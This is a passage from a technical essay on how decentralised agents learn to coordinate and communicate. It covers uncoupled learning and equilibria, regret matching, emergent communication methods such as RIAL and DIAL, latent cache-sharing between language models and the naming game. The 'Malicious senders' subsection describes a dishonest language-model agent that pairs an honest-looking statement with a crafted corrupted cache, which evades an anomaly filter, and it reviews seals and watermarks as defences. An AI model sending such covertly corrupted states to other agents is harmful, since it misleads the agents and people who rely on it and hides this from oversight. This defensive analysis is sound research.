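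### Three robots and two channels

One of their two proofs uses a three-player game. The players could be robots that each transmit on a high or a low channel. Robot 1 does better on a different channel from robot 2, robot 2 from robot 3, and robot 3 from robot 1. Robot i receives aᵢ if it is on the high channel and the next robot is on the low one, 1 if it is on the low channel and the next robot is on the high one, and 0 if they share a channel. In the base game, a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 1.

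With two channels and three robots, some robot always shares with the one it wants to avoid, so no fixed choice of channels is an equilibrium. The robots have to randomise. Let xᵢ be the probability that robot i transmits on the high channel. Robot 1 is willing to randomise only if both channels are equally good for it, which requires

a₁(1 − x₂) = x₂,  so  x₂ = a₁/(1 + a₁)

Robot 2's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on robot 1's payoff, which robot 2 doesn't know. If a₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, robot 2 should use the high channel 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, even though its own payoffs are unchanged and the other two robots still use it half the time.

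Suppose that some uncoupled rule always converges to equilibrium. In the game with a₁ = 1.1, robot 2 must stay put when it plays 0.524 and the others play 1/2, because those strategies are the equilibrium. Its rule depends only on the current strategies and its own payoffs, and both are the same if a₁ is 1. So it also stays put at 0.524 in the base game, where it should move back to 0.5. The same argument applies to every value near 0.5 and to each of the three robots, so no robot corrects its own displacement.

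The last step is to show that such a system is unstable. Near the equilibrium, each robot can respond only to the robot it wants to avoid. The three responses have strengths c, d and e. Whether small disturbances grow or shrink depends on the system's three eigenvalues λ, which satisfy λ³ = cde. These eigenvalues add up to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts, as stability requires. If each robot simply raises the probability of the better channel, then in suitable units c = d = e = −1, and the eigenvalues are −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87i. The complex pair has a positive real part, so the robots spiral away from the equilibrium.

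*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) describes a₁ as a hidden parameter that determines the probability robot 2 must play. But it is hidden only from a player without memory. If robot 2 plays the wrong probability, robot 1 will start to favour one channel, and over time that drift is evidence about a₁. A rule that responds only to current strategies cannot use that evidence. Most of the ways around the theorem add memory, randomness or both, or aim for something less demanding than a Nash equilibrium.

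Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can still reach equilibrium in all two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in two-player potential games, where one function captures both players' incentives. In both classes, a player can infer what it needs to know about the other's payoffs from its own. The climbing game is a potential game, so the theorem doesn't explain why its learners settled on the cell worth 5.

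### Regret matching

Uncoupled learners can always reach a correlated equilibrium. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door, and each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both wait they get nothing, and if both go they collide and each loses 4. A traffic light that signals one robot, chosen at random, to go and the other to wait creates a correlated equilibrium. Neither robot gains by disobeying the light while the other obeys, because going on a wait signal causes a collision and waiting on a go signal leaves both with nothing. Each earns 1.5 on average. In the equilibrium where the robots randomise independently, each goes with probability 2/7 and earns only about 0.29 on average.

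In general, a correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution p over joint actions such that nobody gains by replacing a recommended action j with another action k:

Σ p(s) [uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0

The sum runs over all joint actions s in which player i plays j, and s₋ᵢ means the other players' actions. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' choices are independent.

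The rule that reaches this set without any traffic light is regret matching, which comes from Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. After round t, a player that has just played j calculates, for every other action k, how much better it would have done on average by playing k whenever it played j:

Rᵢ(j, k) = (1/t) Σ [uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ(τ)) − uᵢ(s(τ))]

The sum runs over the past rounds τ in which the agent played j. If the regret Rᵢ(j, k) is positive, the agent switches to k in the next round with probability Rᵢ(j, k)/μ. If the regret is negative, it never switches to k. When it doesn't switch to any other action, it repeats j. The constant μ must be large enough to make switching fairly rare. According to Talebi, it must exceed 2M(m − 1), where m is the number of actions and M is the largest possible size of a payoff.

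At the door, M is 4 and m is 2, so μ can be 10. Suppose a robot has gone through in four of ten rounds, including the last. The other robot waited in two of those four rounds, and the robots collided in the other two. Waiting would have lowered the first robot's payoff by 2 in each round when the other waited and raised it by 5 in each collision. Its regret is (−4 + 10)/10 = 0.6, so it waits in the next round with probability 0.6/μ = 0.06.

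If every player follows this rule, the record of play, meaning the share of rounds in which each joint action occurred, converges with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria. Regret is the same sum as in the definition of correlated equilibrium, with the recorded shares in place of p, so the record satisfies the definition once no positive regret remains. The players' common history coordinates them as the traffic light does, since they all respond to the same past rounds.

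Players do not even need to know their own payoff tables. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a modified rule that achieves a similar result using only the payoffs each player has received, which makes the rule completely uncoupled.

The guarantee covers only the long-run record of play, not what happens in the next round. Talebi simulated regret matching in matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The overall record converged, but averages over windows of 200 rounds kept fluctuating. The set of correlated equilibria can also include bad outcomes. In the corridor game, two robots that independently choose left or right at random collide half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, so the theorem does not rule it out as a long-run result.

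Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly proposed a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must appear either in the equilibrium or in the way players reach it. Nash equilibrium assumes that players choose independently, so the coordination has to come from the learning process, and uncoupledness limits how much that process can provide.

### Trial and error

A convention such as "both keep left" is a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. Players can reach one using memory and random experiments. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled players who remember only the last two rounds can converge to a pure equilibrium with probability one in any game that has one. Remembering a single round is not enough in general.

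Completely uncoupled players can play a Nash equilibrium most of the time if they follow Young's rule in *Learning by trial and error*. This holds in any game that has a pure equilibrium and generic payoffs (roughly, payoffs without coincidental ties). Under the rule, a player occasionally tries a new action and keeps it only if it raises the player's payoff. If a player's payoff drops when it has changed nothing, someone else must have changed their action. The rule distinguishes such a drop from a failed experiment by giving each player a mood, such as content, hopeful or discontent, that determines how it searches.

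An even simpler rule works in weakly acyclic games, where some sequence of improvements by one player at a time leads from any starting point to a pure equilibrium. According to slides by Young hosted by Brookings (2016), if all players experiment at a small enough rate ε and react only to their own recent payoffs, they play a Nash equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time. The climbing game is weakly acyclic because agents that take turns to improve always end at a pure equilibrium. Players following this rule would therefore spend nearly all their time at 7 or 11, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

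The players never stop experimenting, so play occasionally leaves the equilibrium. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong cite a proof by Babichenko that no single completely uncoupled rule leads to a pure equilibrium in nearly every game that has one, whereas such rules can reach approximate equilibria. Babichenko's result is compatible with Young's because Young's rule doesn't guarantee that the players will settle permanently.

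None of this helps the three robots with two channels, because their game has no pure equilibrium. For mixed equilibria, Foster and Young's *Regret Testing* describes completely uncoupled rules that bring behaviour in each round arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player game.

### Rules with extra memory

Another approach keeps the smooth, deterministic rules of the 2003 theorem but gives each player internal variables besides its strategy. These might track changes in the player's payoffs, so that it responds to their trend as well as their current level. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) reports a simulation of the three-player game in which one player anticipated in this way and the other two followed the plain rule. All three converged to the equilibrium.

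They proved that such rules exist for any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions, provided that payoffs come from pairwise interactions. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) extended this to finite games in general, under a mild regularity condition, and to players who see only the payoffs they receive. Convergence is guaranteed only when the players start near the equilibrium, and it still holds if the payoffs change slightly.

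But no single rule works in every game. In the 2023 paper, any linear rule of this kind that succeeds in the three-player game fails if one player's payoffs are multiplied by a suitable constant, even though this doesn't change the equilibrium. The later paper constructs two four-player games with identical payoff tables, one with the players in a ring and the other with the players in two pairs. Any rule that is stable at the mixed equilibrium of one game is unstable at that of the other, because stability requires a certain determinant to be positive, and its sign differs between the two games.

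The existence proofs also rely on more knowledge than the players have. They use methods from decentralised control, where an engineer who knows the whole system designs a separate controller for each part. Toonsi and Shamma say that their theorem does not show how the players could find suitable rules themselves. Whoever chooses the rules may therefore need to know all the players' payoffs, even though each player learns without knowing the others'.

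Some mixed equilibria are not worth reaching. In the corridor game's mixed equilibrium, robots collide half the time. A rule that stabilises it must be internally unstable, and may therefore fail to find the best action even when payoffs are constant. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) has a more general result for a common family of gradual learning rules: if a mixed equilibrium is stable in a sense that guarantees these rules can learn it, no small joint change would make every player better off, ignoring parts of the payoffs that a player's own actions cannot affect. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many rounds.

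### How many rounds it takes

Random search may succeed eventually but take far too long. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved limits that hold for every uncoupled rule, however much memory, randomness or computing power it uses. They considered approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. For some constant ε > 0, the number of rounds in the worst case is at least:

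- a power of N for two players with N actions each;
- 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0, for n players with two actions each.

The second bound grows exponentially with the number of players. It holds even if a small fraction of them are allowed to act arbitrarily.

The proof treats learning as communication. Each player starts out knowing only its own payoffs, and its actions in each round reveal a few bits about them. A rule that converged quickly would let the players find an equilibrium by exchanging few bits, which Babichenko and Rubinstein show is impossible. Letting the players talk would not help, because the bound applies to messages of any kind. Checking a proposed equilibrium, however, takes very little communication, since each player only has to report whether it wants to deviate.

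Agents need much less communication to reach a correlated equilibrium. With a fixed number of actions per player, the amount needed grows only polynomially with the number of players. In two-player zero-sum games, simple learning processes converge rapidly to an approximate equilibrium, as Roughgarden (2017) notes in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*.

A central controller would not remove all the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium. If it first had to collect the payoffs from the players, it would face the same communication bound. A controller that already knew all the payoffs would still have a hard computation to do, because under a standard assumption no polynomial-time method can find a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game.

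### What this means for autonomous agents

The autonomy condition lets agents use any message they receive, including one that describes another agent's payoffs, so they need not be uncoupled. If robot 1 announces that a₁ is 1.1, robot 2 can compute 0.524 and play it without a central process choosing for either of them. The 2003 theorem therefore limits autonomous agents that keep their payoffs private or have reason to doubt others' payoff reports. For these agents, autonomy in learning restricts which outcomes anyone can guarantee, and in large groups it can make a Nash equilibrium unreachable in practice. They can still coordinate by reaching conventions through trial and error, or a correlated equilibrium through regret matching.

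These positive results assume that all the players follow suitable rules. In Talebi's account, players may minimise regret in different ways, but they must all minimise it. An agent that meets an outsider cannot assume that the outsider does so, even if the agent itself learned without central control. The theorems therefore give little support to the assumption that autonomously trained agents would cope better with outsiders. They do show that agents with compatible learning rules can coordinate without a shared trainer.

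## Messages versus access to another agent's internal states

The players in the repeated games of the previous section could watch each other act but did not know each other's payoffs. Van Eecke and Beuls similarly rule out "mind-reading" for agents that learn to communicate. An agent may receive any signal its partner sends, but may not access the partner's weights, gradients or activations (the numbers a network computes on the way from its input to its output).

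The ban on access to another agent's internal states still allows feedback. In a language game, the speaker tells the hearer how the exchange turned out, which a robot could do by pointing at the object it meant. A gradient contains much more information than a pointing gesture, because it shows how each number in a message should change to reduce the listener's error. Calculating it requires the listener's weights and observations.

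Researchers have often used gradients in this way because agents without them may never start to communicate. So the ban has a drawback, at least for agents whose signals mean nothing at first.

### RIAL and DIAL

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared learning with and without passing gradients between agents. The agents cooperated for a shared reward and could exchange only a few bits at each step.

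Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats a message as another kind of action, which agents learn by trial and error:

1. Each agent's network takes in its latest observation, the message it has just received, its own last action and message, and a running memory of earlier steps.
2. The network estimates the value of every available action and of every available message.
3. The agent picks the action and the message with the highest estimates. It occasionally picks at random instead, in order to explore.
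4. When the reward arrives, Q-learning corrects the estimates for the chosen action and message.

No gradient leaves the agent's own network. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version with parameter sharing.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the networks during training:

1. The speaker's network estimates the values of its actions as before, but its message is a real number m.
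2. The training program adds random noise to m, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and feeds it into the listener's network at the next step.
3. The listener acts, and the program compares the listener's estimate of the reward with the reward it received.
4. The program calculates how the listener's error would change if m were slightly different. It passes this gradient back through the channel and uses it to adjust the speaker's weights.
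5. After training, the speaker sends 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise.

The noise prepares the agents for the last step, when each message is rounded to a bit. In one task, messages trained without noise clustered around the middle of the range, where rounding would lose the differences between them. Adding noise separated the messages into two groups, one for each bit value.

A trained DIAL agent therefore sends the same kind of message as a trained RIAL agent.

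### Why trial and error can stall

Foerster and colleagues explain DIAL's advantage with a two-agent game about parity. Agent 1 sees a random bit s₁ and sends a one-bit message. Agent 2 sees its own random bit s₂, receives the message and chooses an action a₂, which is 0 or 1 here. Both agents receive

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂)

The reward is +1 if the sum of the three numbers is even and −1 if it is odd. If agent 1 reports s₁ truthfully and agent 2 knows what the report means, they can win every round.

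Suppose agent 2 still chooses at random. When s₁ is 0, the four equally likely combinations of s₂ and a₂ give rewards of +1, −1, −1 and +1, which average 0. When s₁ is 1, the signs are reversed and the average is again 0. This is true whichever message agent 1 sends. If agent 1's estimate for each message is also 0, RIAL's expected correction is 0 − 0 = 0. Agent 2 has no reason to use the message either, because a message unrelated to s₁ doesn't help it choose.

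The gradient in DIAL does not average out in this way. A simplified listener shows why. Let k = (−1)^(s₂ + a₂), which is +1 or −1 depending on what agent 2 saw and did. The reward is then k when s₁ is 0 and −k when s₁ is 1. Suppose that agent 2 estimates the reward as

Q = w × m × k

where w is a small starting weight, say 0.1, and m is the real-valued message, which starts at 0. The listener's squared error is (r − Q)². At m = 0, its slope with respect to m is

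−2 × w × k × r

This is −0.2 when s₁ is 0, because k × k = 1, and +0.2 when s₁ is 1, whatever s₂ and a₂ are. Training reduces the error, so each round pushes the message up when s₁ = 0 and down when s₁ = 1. Once the messages differ, they help predict the reward, so the listener's weight w grows too.

Agent 1 could not have computed this from the reward, because it has no access to k. The gradient combines the reward with agent 2's private bit, action and weights. The gradient would also vanish if w were exactly 0, but randomly initialized weights almost never cancel exactly.

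An expected signal of zero doesn't make learning impossible. In any finite run of rounds, one message will do slightly better by luck, and the agents may build on that. Luck is less likely to be enough if messages cost something, as Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, showed with an even simpler game. Agent A is in state 1 or 2 and can say X or Y at a cost. Agent B can pay to listen and then guesses the state. Each gets +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. If A speaks and B listens, their expected reward before costs is

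(p₁ − p₂)(q_X − q_Y)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that A says X in states 1 and 2, and q_X and q_Y are the probabilities that B guesses state 1 after hearing X or Y. With a perfect code, the reward is 1. In the simulations, all four probabilities started between 0.4 and 0.6, so the reward was at first no more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If 0.1 is deducted from A's reward each time it speaks, speaking at first loses A more reward than it gains, and A may learn to stay silent before X and Y mean anything.

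The agents were less likely to succeed as the cost rose. When they could also see each other's rewards and used them to predict each other's behaviour, they agreed on a code even at high cost, although success fell to about half when both tried to reason two steps ahead. An agent can learn of a partner's reward without access to its internal states if the partner reacts visibly to the reward, since that reaction can be observed like any other behaviour.

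### The switch riddle

Foerster and colleagues tested their methods on a puzzle about prisoners. Each day, a warden picks one prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light bulb. The prisoners can communicate only through the bulb, which carries one bit. The chosen prisoner sees whether it is on, may switch it, and may announce that everyone has now visited the room. The prisoners go free if the announcement is true and die if it is false. In the simulated version, the reward is +1 for a true announcement, −1 for a false one and 0 if time runs out.

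With three agents and a limit of six days, RIAL and DIAL both learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without parameter sharing. In DIAL's code, from the third day onward, the bulb showed whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room. Two settings were enough because the third prisoner to visit would make the announcement.

With four agents and ten days, DIAL with parameter sharing did best. RIAL without parameter sharing, the only fully decentralised method in the comparison, did no better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL without sharing performed about as well as RIAL with it, so each kind of central access helped on its own. Adding a fourth agent makes such a difference because the number of possible policies grows so fast. By Foerster and colleagues' formula, each agent has 4^88,572 policies in the four-agent game.

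In a third task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit, sent one bit per step for four steps, and then had to name the other's digit. DIAL learned to send the digit in a binary code, while RIAL failed to learn.

These experiments show that decentralised learners can fail where centrally trained ones succeed. The failure may not be inevitable, because RIAL agents have no incentive to use the channel except the task reward.

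### Helping decentralised learners to start

#### Rewarding informative speech and attentive listening

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) added a term to each agent's training objective to encourage communication. Each agent still learned only from its own experience.

The speaker's term favours messages that depend on what the speaker has experienced. It uses the mutual information between the message m and the speaker's history x:

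I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A speaker that always sends the same symbol scores 0 because H(m) is 0. One that picks symbols at random also scores 0, because its messages are just as unpredictable when its history is known. A speaker that sees one of ten equally likely digits and has a different symbol for each scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Maximising this score directly led to poor solutions, so Eccles and colleagues instead set a target for the second entropy that left some randomness in the speaker's messages.

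The listener's term rewards the listener for how much its action probabilities change when the messages are blanked out. Both terms help communication start, because once one agent treats the symbols as meaningful, the other has something to learn from. They don't make the messages useful, since a speaker can be informative about irrelevant things and a listener can respond to every message in the wrong way.

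In the first test, a speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener. The listener saw another digit and had to name the sum. Without the extra terms, none of 50 runs produced useful communication, and the agents were right 10% of the time, which is the best they could do without messages. The listening term alone led to useful communication in 88% of runs, the signalling term alone in 98%, and both together in every run.

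The second test was a longer game in which one agent could see treasure in one of four tunnels but only the other could reach it. The share of runs with useful communication rose from 28% without the extra terms to 94% with both, but the codes were often crude. In a typical successful run, the first agent reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. If it wasn't, the partner had to search the other three. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the messages in that run with a constant signal for one tunnel, the partner reached that tunnel in about 36 steps instead of 101, so it was acting on the messages it received.

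*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extended the signalling term to real-valued messages. The paper tested the term with gradients flowing through the channel, with trial and error, and with both combined.

#### Messages that describe what the speaker sees

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) trained the speaker's messages without rewards. Each agent has an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The agent compresses what it sees, rounds the result to a short string of discrete symbols, and sends that as its message. It can train the autoencoder by itself because it needs only its own observations to check the reconstruction. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn how to act on other agents' messages.

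This splits a hard joint problem into two easier ones. The speaker's messages carry information from early on, whether or not anyone understands them, and the listener learns to interpret a code that no longer depends on the listener's own behaviour.

Lin and colleagues tried three games. In the first, two agents had to name the kind of object in each other's picture. In the second, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents searched a grid for a goal.

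| Method | Naming pictures (reward, maximum 1) | Two doors (reward, maximum 1) | Finding the goal (steps, fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Trial and error | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Trial and error with the signalling and listening terms | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Autoencoded messages | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

When Lin and colleagues added a message policy, trained with rewards, on top of the autoencoder, results got worse in the first two games and stayed about the same in the third. They suggest that this brought back the problem that speaker and listener must explore together.

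The method has limits that matter when agents meet unfamiliar partners. The agents trained separately, but they all had the same architecture and reconstruction objective. They also broadcast everything they saw, relevant or not, which breaks the companion rule against broadcasting. Lin and colleagues point out that agents need not use the same symbols for the same things. A listener that has learned one partner's code would therefore have to start again with a new partner, though it could do so without access to that partner's network.

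By 2026, large populations of neural agents could agree on words without sharing gradients, as noted in the first section. The four-prisoner result from 2016 therefore applied only to one learning rule of that time. With later methods, decentralised agents have learned to communicate in some games that plain trial and error could not solve.

### Latent communication between language models

Language models already share a language, so they don't face the deadlock of the parity game. Researchers have nevertheless begun to connect these models' internal states, this time while the agents are acting, to make communication more efficient. A model has to write a message one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the receiver has to process it again, and details may get lost.

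In latent communication, one model passes internal numerical states to another in place of words. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey with a cut-off in mid-July 2026, compares eighteen works and finds three main things that models pass:

- Embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. A sender can blend the embeddings of several possible next words instead of choosing one.
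- Hidden states, the vectors that come out of a layer inside the network.
- Key-value caches, which hold a record of everything the model has processed, at every layer.

Caches need some explanation. For every token it reads, each layer of a language model calculates a key kₜ and a value vₜ, both of them lists of numbers. To process a later token, the layer calculates a query q, compares it with the earlier keys, and takes a weighted average of the values:

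output = Σ wₜ vₜ,  where wₜ is proportional to exp(q · kₜ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. The model stores the keys and values in its cache to avoid recalculating them. If a program places a sender model's cache in front of the receiver's own, the sum also runs over the sender's tokens. The receiver then continues as if it had processed the sender's input and generated the sender's reasoning itself.

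*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents share their internal states. Each agent reads its instructions, then for a number of steps feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of generating words. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent. In a typical chain, a planner, a critic and a refiner work this way, and only a final solver writes text. The method needs no extra training.

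#### Why the models usually have to match

Twelve of the eighteen works in Liu's survey assume that the sender and receiver are the same model. A cache has a fixed number of layers and a fixed size at each layer, so one model's cache may not fit into another model. Even when the sizes match, two separately trained models may use the same position in a vector for different features. Text avoids both problems because the receiver calculates its own keys and values from the words.

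A trained adapter can translate between two models. The one in *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) projects one model's cache into the other's and fuses the two. Training the adapter requires access to both models' internals, and Liu warns that an adapter trained for one pair of models or one kind of task may not work for another.

*Think Before You Speak* (2026) connects models of different sizes without training, but their caches must have identical dimensions. Both models receive the same prompt, and a program takes a weighted average of their caches, using one weight for all layers. This therefore combines two interpretations of the same text and doesn't pass on anything that only one model received.

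#### The reported gains and their audit

Both 2025 papers report higher accuracy than communicating in text, with less computation or delay. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) puts LatentMAS's reported gains at 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points in average accuracy and a roughly fourfold speedup.

A gain of this kind doesn't establish that the receiver used what the sender had worked out, because extra internal state might help for some other reason. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by swapping the caches. If the receiver uses what the sender worked out about a particular question, it should do worse with a cache from a different question.

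The first task was designed so that the receiver could not do it alone. The sender was given four pairings of made-up words, and the receiver had to pick which of four words went with a given one. All three systems in the table used Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, as the receiver. KVComm passes on only some layers of the cache, 11 of 36 in this test. Each figure is the share of correct answers in 1,500 trials.

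| Cache that the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 100% | 32% | 23% |
| One from another example | 11% | 23% | 23% |
| One without the relevant facts | 24% | 24% | 21% |
| One filled with zeros | 2% | 24% | 6% |

LatentMAS passed on the private facts perfectly. When the receiver was given the wrong cache, about 64% of its answers matched that cache's contents, so it was clearly using the cache. KVComm passed on a little of the private information. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the private facts through Cache-to-Cache, but they tested only one released adapter and do not claim that Cache-to-Cache's reported gains are spurious.

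Cheng and colleagues then turned to standard tests, where the receiver sees the whole question and can solve it alone. With LatentMAS on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 93.68% whether the receiver got the right cache or one from another problem. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the advantage of the right cache was less than 2.8 points in every test; 2.8 points is the smallest average gain over text in LatentMAS's own results. The only detectable advantage was 1.5 points, for the smallest model on mathematics. With a model from another family, they found no advantage but could not rule out one of 2.8 points.

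On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using the wrong patient's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver benefited from having a well-formed cache, almost regardless of what was in it, so the gain is poor evidence that one agent has used the content of another's internal states. The audit did not compare LatentMAS with text messages, so LatentMAS may still be faster or more accurate than text on such tests.

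The results in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. The agents, all copies of one model, passed on the cache from a single layer. They scored up to 23.3 points higher than agents that passed on the cache from every layer, and did about as well as agents that wrote to each other. The solver was also given the question in these tests, so a fuller copy of the other agents' states may have been mostly a distraction.

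Latent messages help more when each agent has read something different. Rossi and colleagues gave three agents different Wikipedia pages and had a fourth combine their findings. The senders could not pass on their complete caches because these left the receiver no room to write an answer. A cache for Qwen3-8B takes 144 kibibytes per token, or almost 6 gigabytes for a sender that has read 40,000 tokens. In their method, CacheBack, the receiver first requests the information it needs, and each sender uses its own attention weights to select the relevant parts of its material. Using Qwen3-8B and a quarter of the cache positions, the agents answered 55.3% of questions correctly, compared with 40.7% when they wrote reports. The median time fell from 612 to 192 seconds.

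Some of this gain may have little to do with latent states. Rossi and colleagues note that the selected source positions could also be sent as ordinary tokens. That part of the message would then be a set of excerpts from the pages, which autonomous agents could also send each other.

#### Malicious senders

A readable message gives the receiver, or a person supervising it, a chance to notice that something is wrong. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies what happens without that chance. In the system it describes, several specialists each hold part of the evidence, and each sends a coordinator a short written statement, which a verifier can check, along with its full cache.

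On 65 problems with divided evidence and honest specialists, the coordinator gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time with the caches, compared with 23.1% when the agents only wrote to each other. With so few problems, this difference is uncertain. In a separate check on 21 problems that the system had solved, removing one essential specialist changed the answer to 10 of them.

A dishonest specialist could write a plausible statement and send a corrupted cache with it. Crude corruption reduced accuracy almost to zero. Checking the statements didn't help, because nothing was wrong with them. Brito and Baquero could filter out some crude corruption by checking caches for unusually large numbers, but a carefully designed cache passed this filter every time and cut accuracy from 32.3% to 7.7%.

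Protecting caches in transit was more successful. A cryptographic seal let the coordinator accept all 774 honest caches and reject all 295 altered ones. The seal proves who sent a cache and that it has not changed since, but it does not protect against a specialist that corrupts a cache before sealing it.

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) hides a faint statistical mark in the cache's numbers, using a secret key for each agent. A verification module checks the mark at every handover, and it made no errors in 1,500 handovers. This lets the system's operator detect forged or altered caches, but it gives only partial protection against an agent that marks its own corrupted output.

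The operator also gains power, because it holds a master secret that it can use to derive every agent's key and has full access to every agent's internals. That may be acceptable when one company runs the whole team. Rival companies are unlikely to accept it, even though they have more reason to distrust each other and so need the protection more. Liu recommends that agents from different organisations combine a readable message with the latent one, and treat the latent part as untrusted data.

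Malicious senders can also use false text to mislead a language model. But a person can read the text afterwards, and another agent can check it against other evidence.

### Which clause each method breaks, and when

| Method | During training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| RIAL with separate networks | Meets the condition if agents can observe the shared reward | Meets it |
| RIAL with parameter sharing | Central control: one process trains a network for everyone | Meets it |
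| DIAL | Central control and mind-reading: a program uses the listener's network to adjust the speaker's | Meets it, since messages are bits |
| Signalling and listening terms | As for RIAL with separate networks | Meets it |
| Autoencoded messages | As for RIAL with separate networks | Meets it, but agents broadcast |
| LatentMAS | No joint training, but the agents are copies of one model | Breaks the clause on sensors and actuators |
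| Cache-to-Cache | The adapter's training needs both models' internal states | Breaks the clause on sensors and actuators |

One could object to the entries for the last two systems in use. A cache arrives from outside, as a message does, so it could count as an observation, and the port that receives it as a sensor. The cache would then be part of the receiver's local history, and using it would satisfy the test for decentralised execution from the second section.

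A model that receives the sentence "the door is locked" interprets it for itself, computing keys and values from the words in light of its instructions and what it has already read. If it receives a cache instead, the sender has already computed the keys and values, and the receiver's layers process them as part of its own earlier context. The sender has in effect written to the receiver's memory, which the actuator clause forbids. The receiver still chooses its own words, so the clause requiring it to make its own decisions is met, at least formally.

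Whether there is also central control depends on what moves the cache between agents. A program that copies states between four agents has access that none of them has, and it changes how they choose, so it fits the working definition of central control. Two agents that agreed to exchange caches directly would have no central controller, but they would still have access to each other's internal states.

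These differences in timing affect the third premise of the argument for autonomy, which holds that communication learned with special access fails, or cannot adapt, once the access is gone. DIAL agents lose the access as soon as training ends, yet they continue to communicate with each other. They have difficulty when they meet a stranger, which supplies no gradient. Like an agent trained with a central critic, a DIAL agent can still learn by trial and error, but in the parity game its success depends on how the stranger behaves. If the stranger is also a beginner that chooses at random, the expected signal is zero again. If the stranger instead always picks the action that makes the sum of its own bit, the message and the action even, the speaker gets +1 when its message equals s₁ and −1 otherwise, so it can soon learn what to send.

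Lőrincz and colleagues observe that an agent whose behaviour stays fixed acts as a teacher. Gradients help most when two beginners have to invent a code together, and less when a newcomer has to learn a code its partner already uses.

Language models that use latent communication can go back to writing when they need to communicate with an outside agent whose internal states they cannot read. Writing is slower and perhaps less detailed, but the models can still use the language they learned from human text before anyone connected their caches.

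## How a population can agree on words without a coordinator

Two agents learning to signal need to agree only with each other, but agents in a population meet many partners, and separate pairs can settle on different words for the same thing. The naming game is the standard model of how these local agreements can develop into one shared convention without a coordinator. Steels introduced it in 1995 for whole vocabularies, and *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) reduced it to names for a single object.

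### The naming game

Each of N agents keeps a list of words for the object. All the lists start out empty. In every round:

1. The experimenter's program picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker picks a word at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and says it.
3. If the listener already has the word, the round succeeds, and both agents delete all their other words.
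4. If the listener doesn't have the word, the round fails and the listener adds it to its list.

A game between three agents could go as follows.

| Round | Speaker and listener | Word | Agent 1 then has | Agent 2 then has | Agent 3 then has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | bako (new) | bako | bako | nothing |
| 2 | 3 to 2 | timu (new) | bako | bako, timu | timu |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | timu | bako, timu | bako, timu | timu |
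| 4 | 1 to 3 | timu | timu | bako, timu | timu |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | timu | timu | timu | timu |

After round 5, no agent has another word to say. The outcome depended on chance. If agent 2 had said "bako" in round 3, agent 1 would have recognised it, agent 2 would have deleted "timu", and "bako" would have been ahead.

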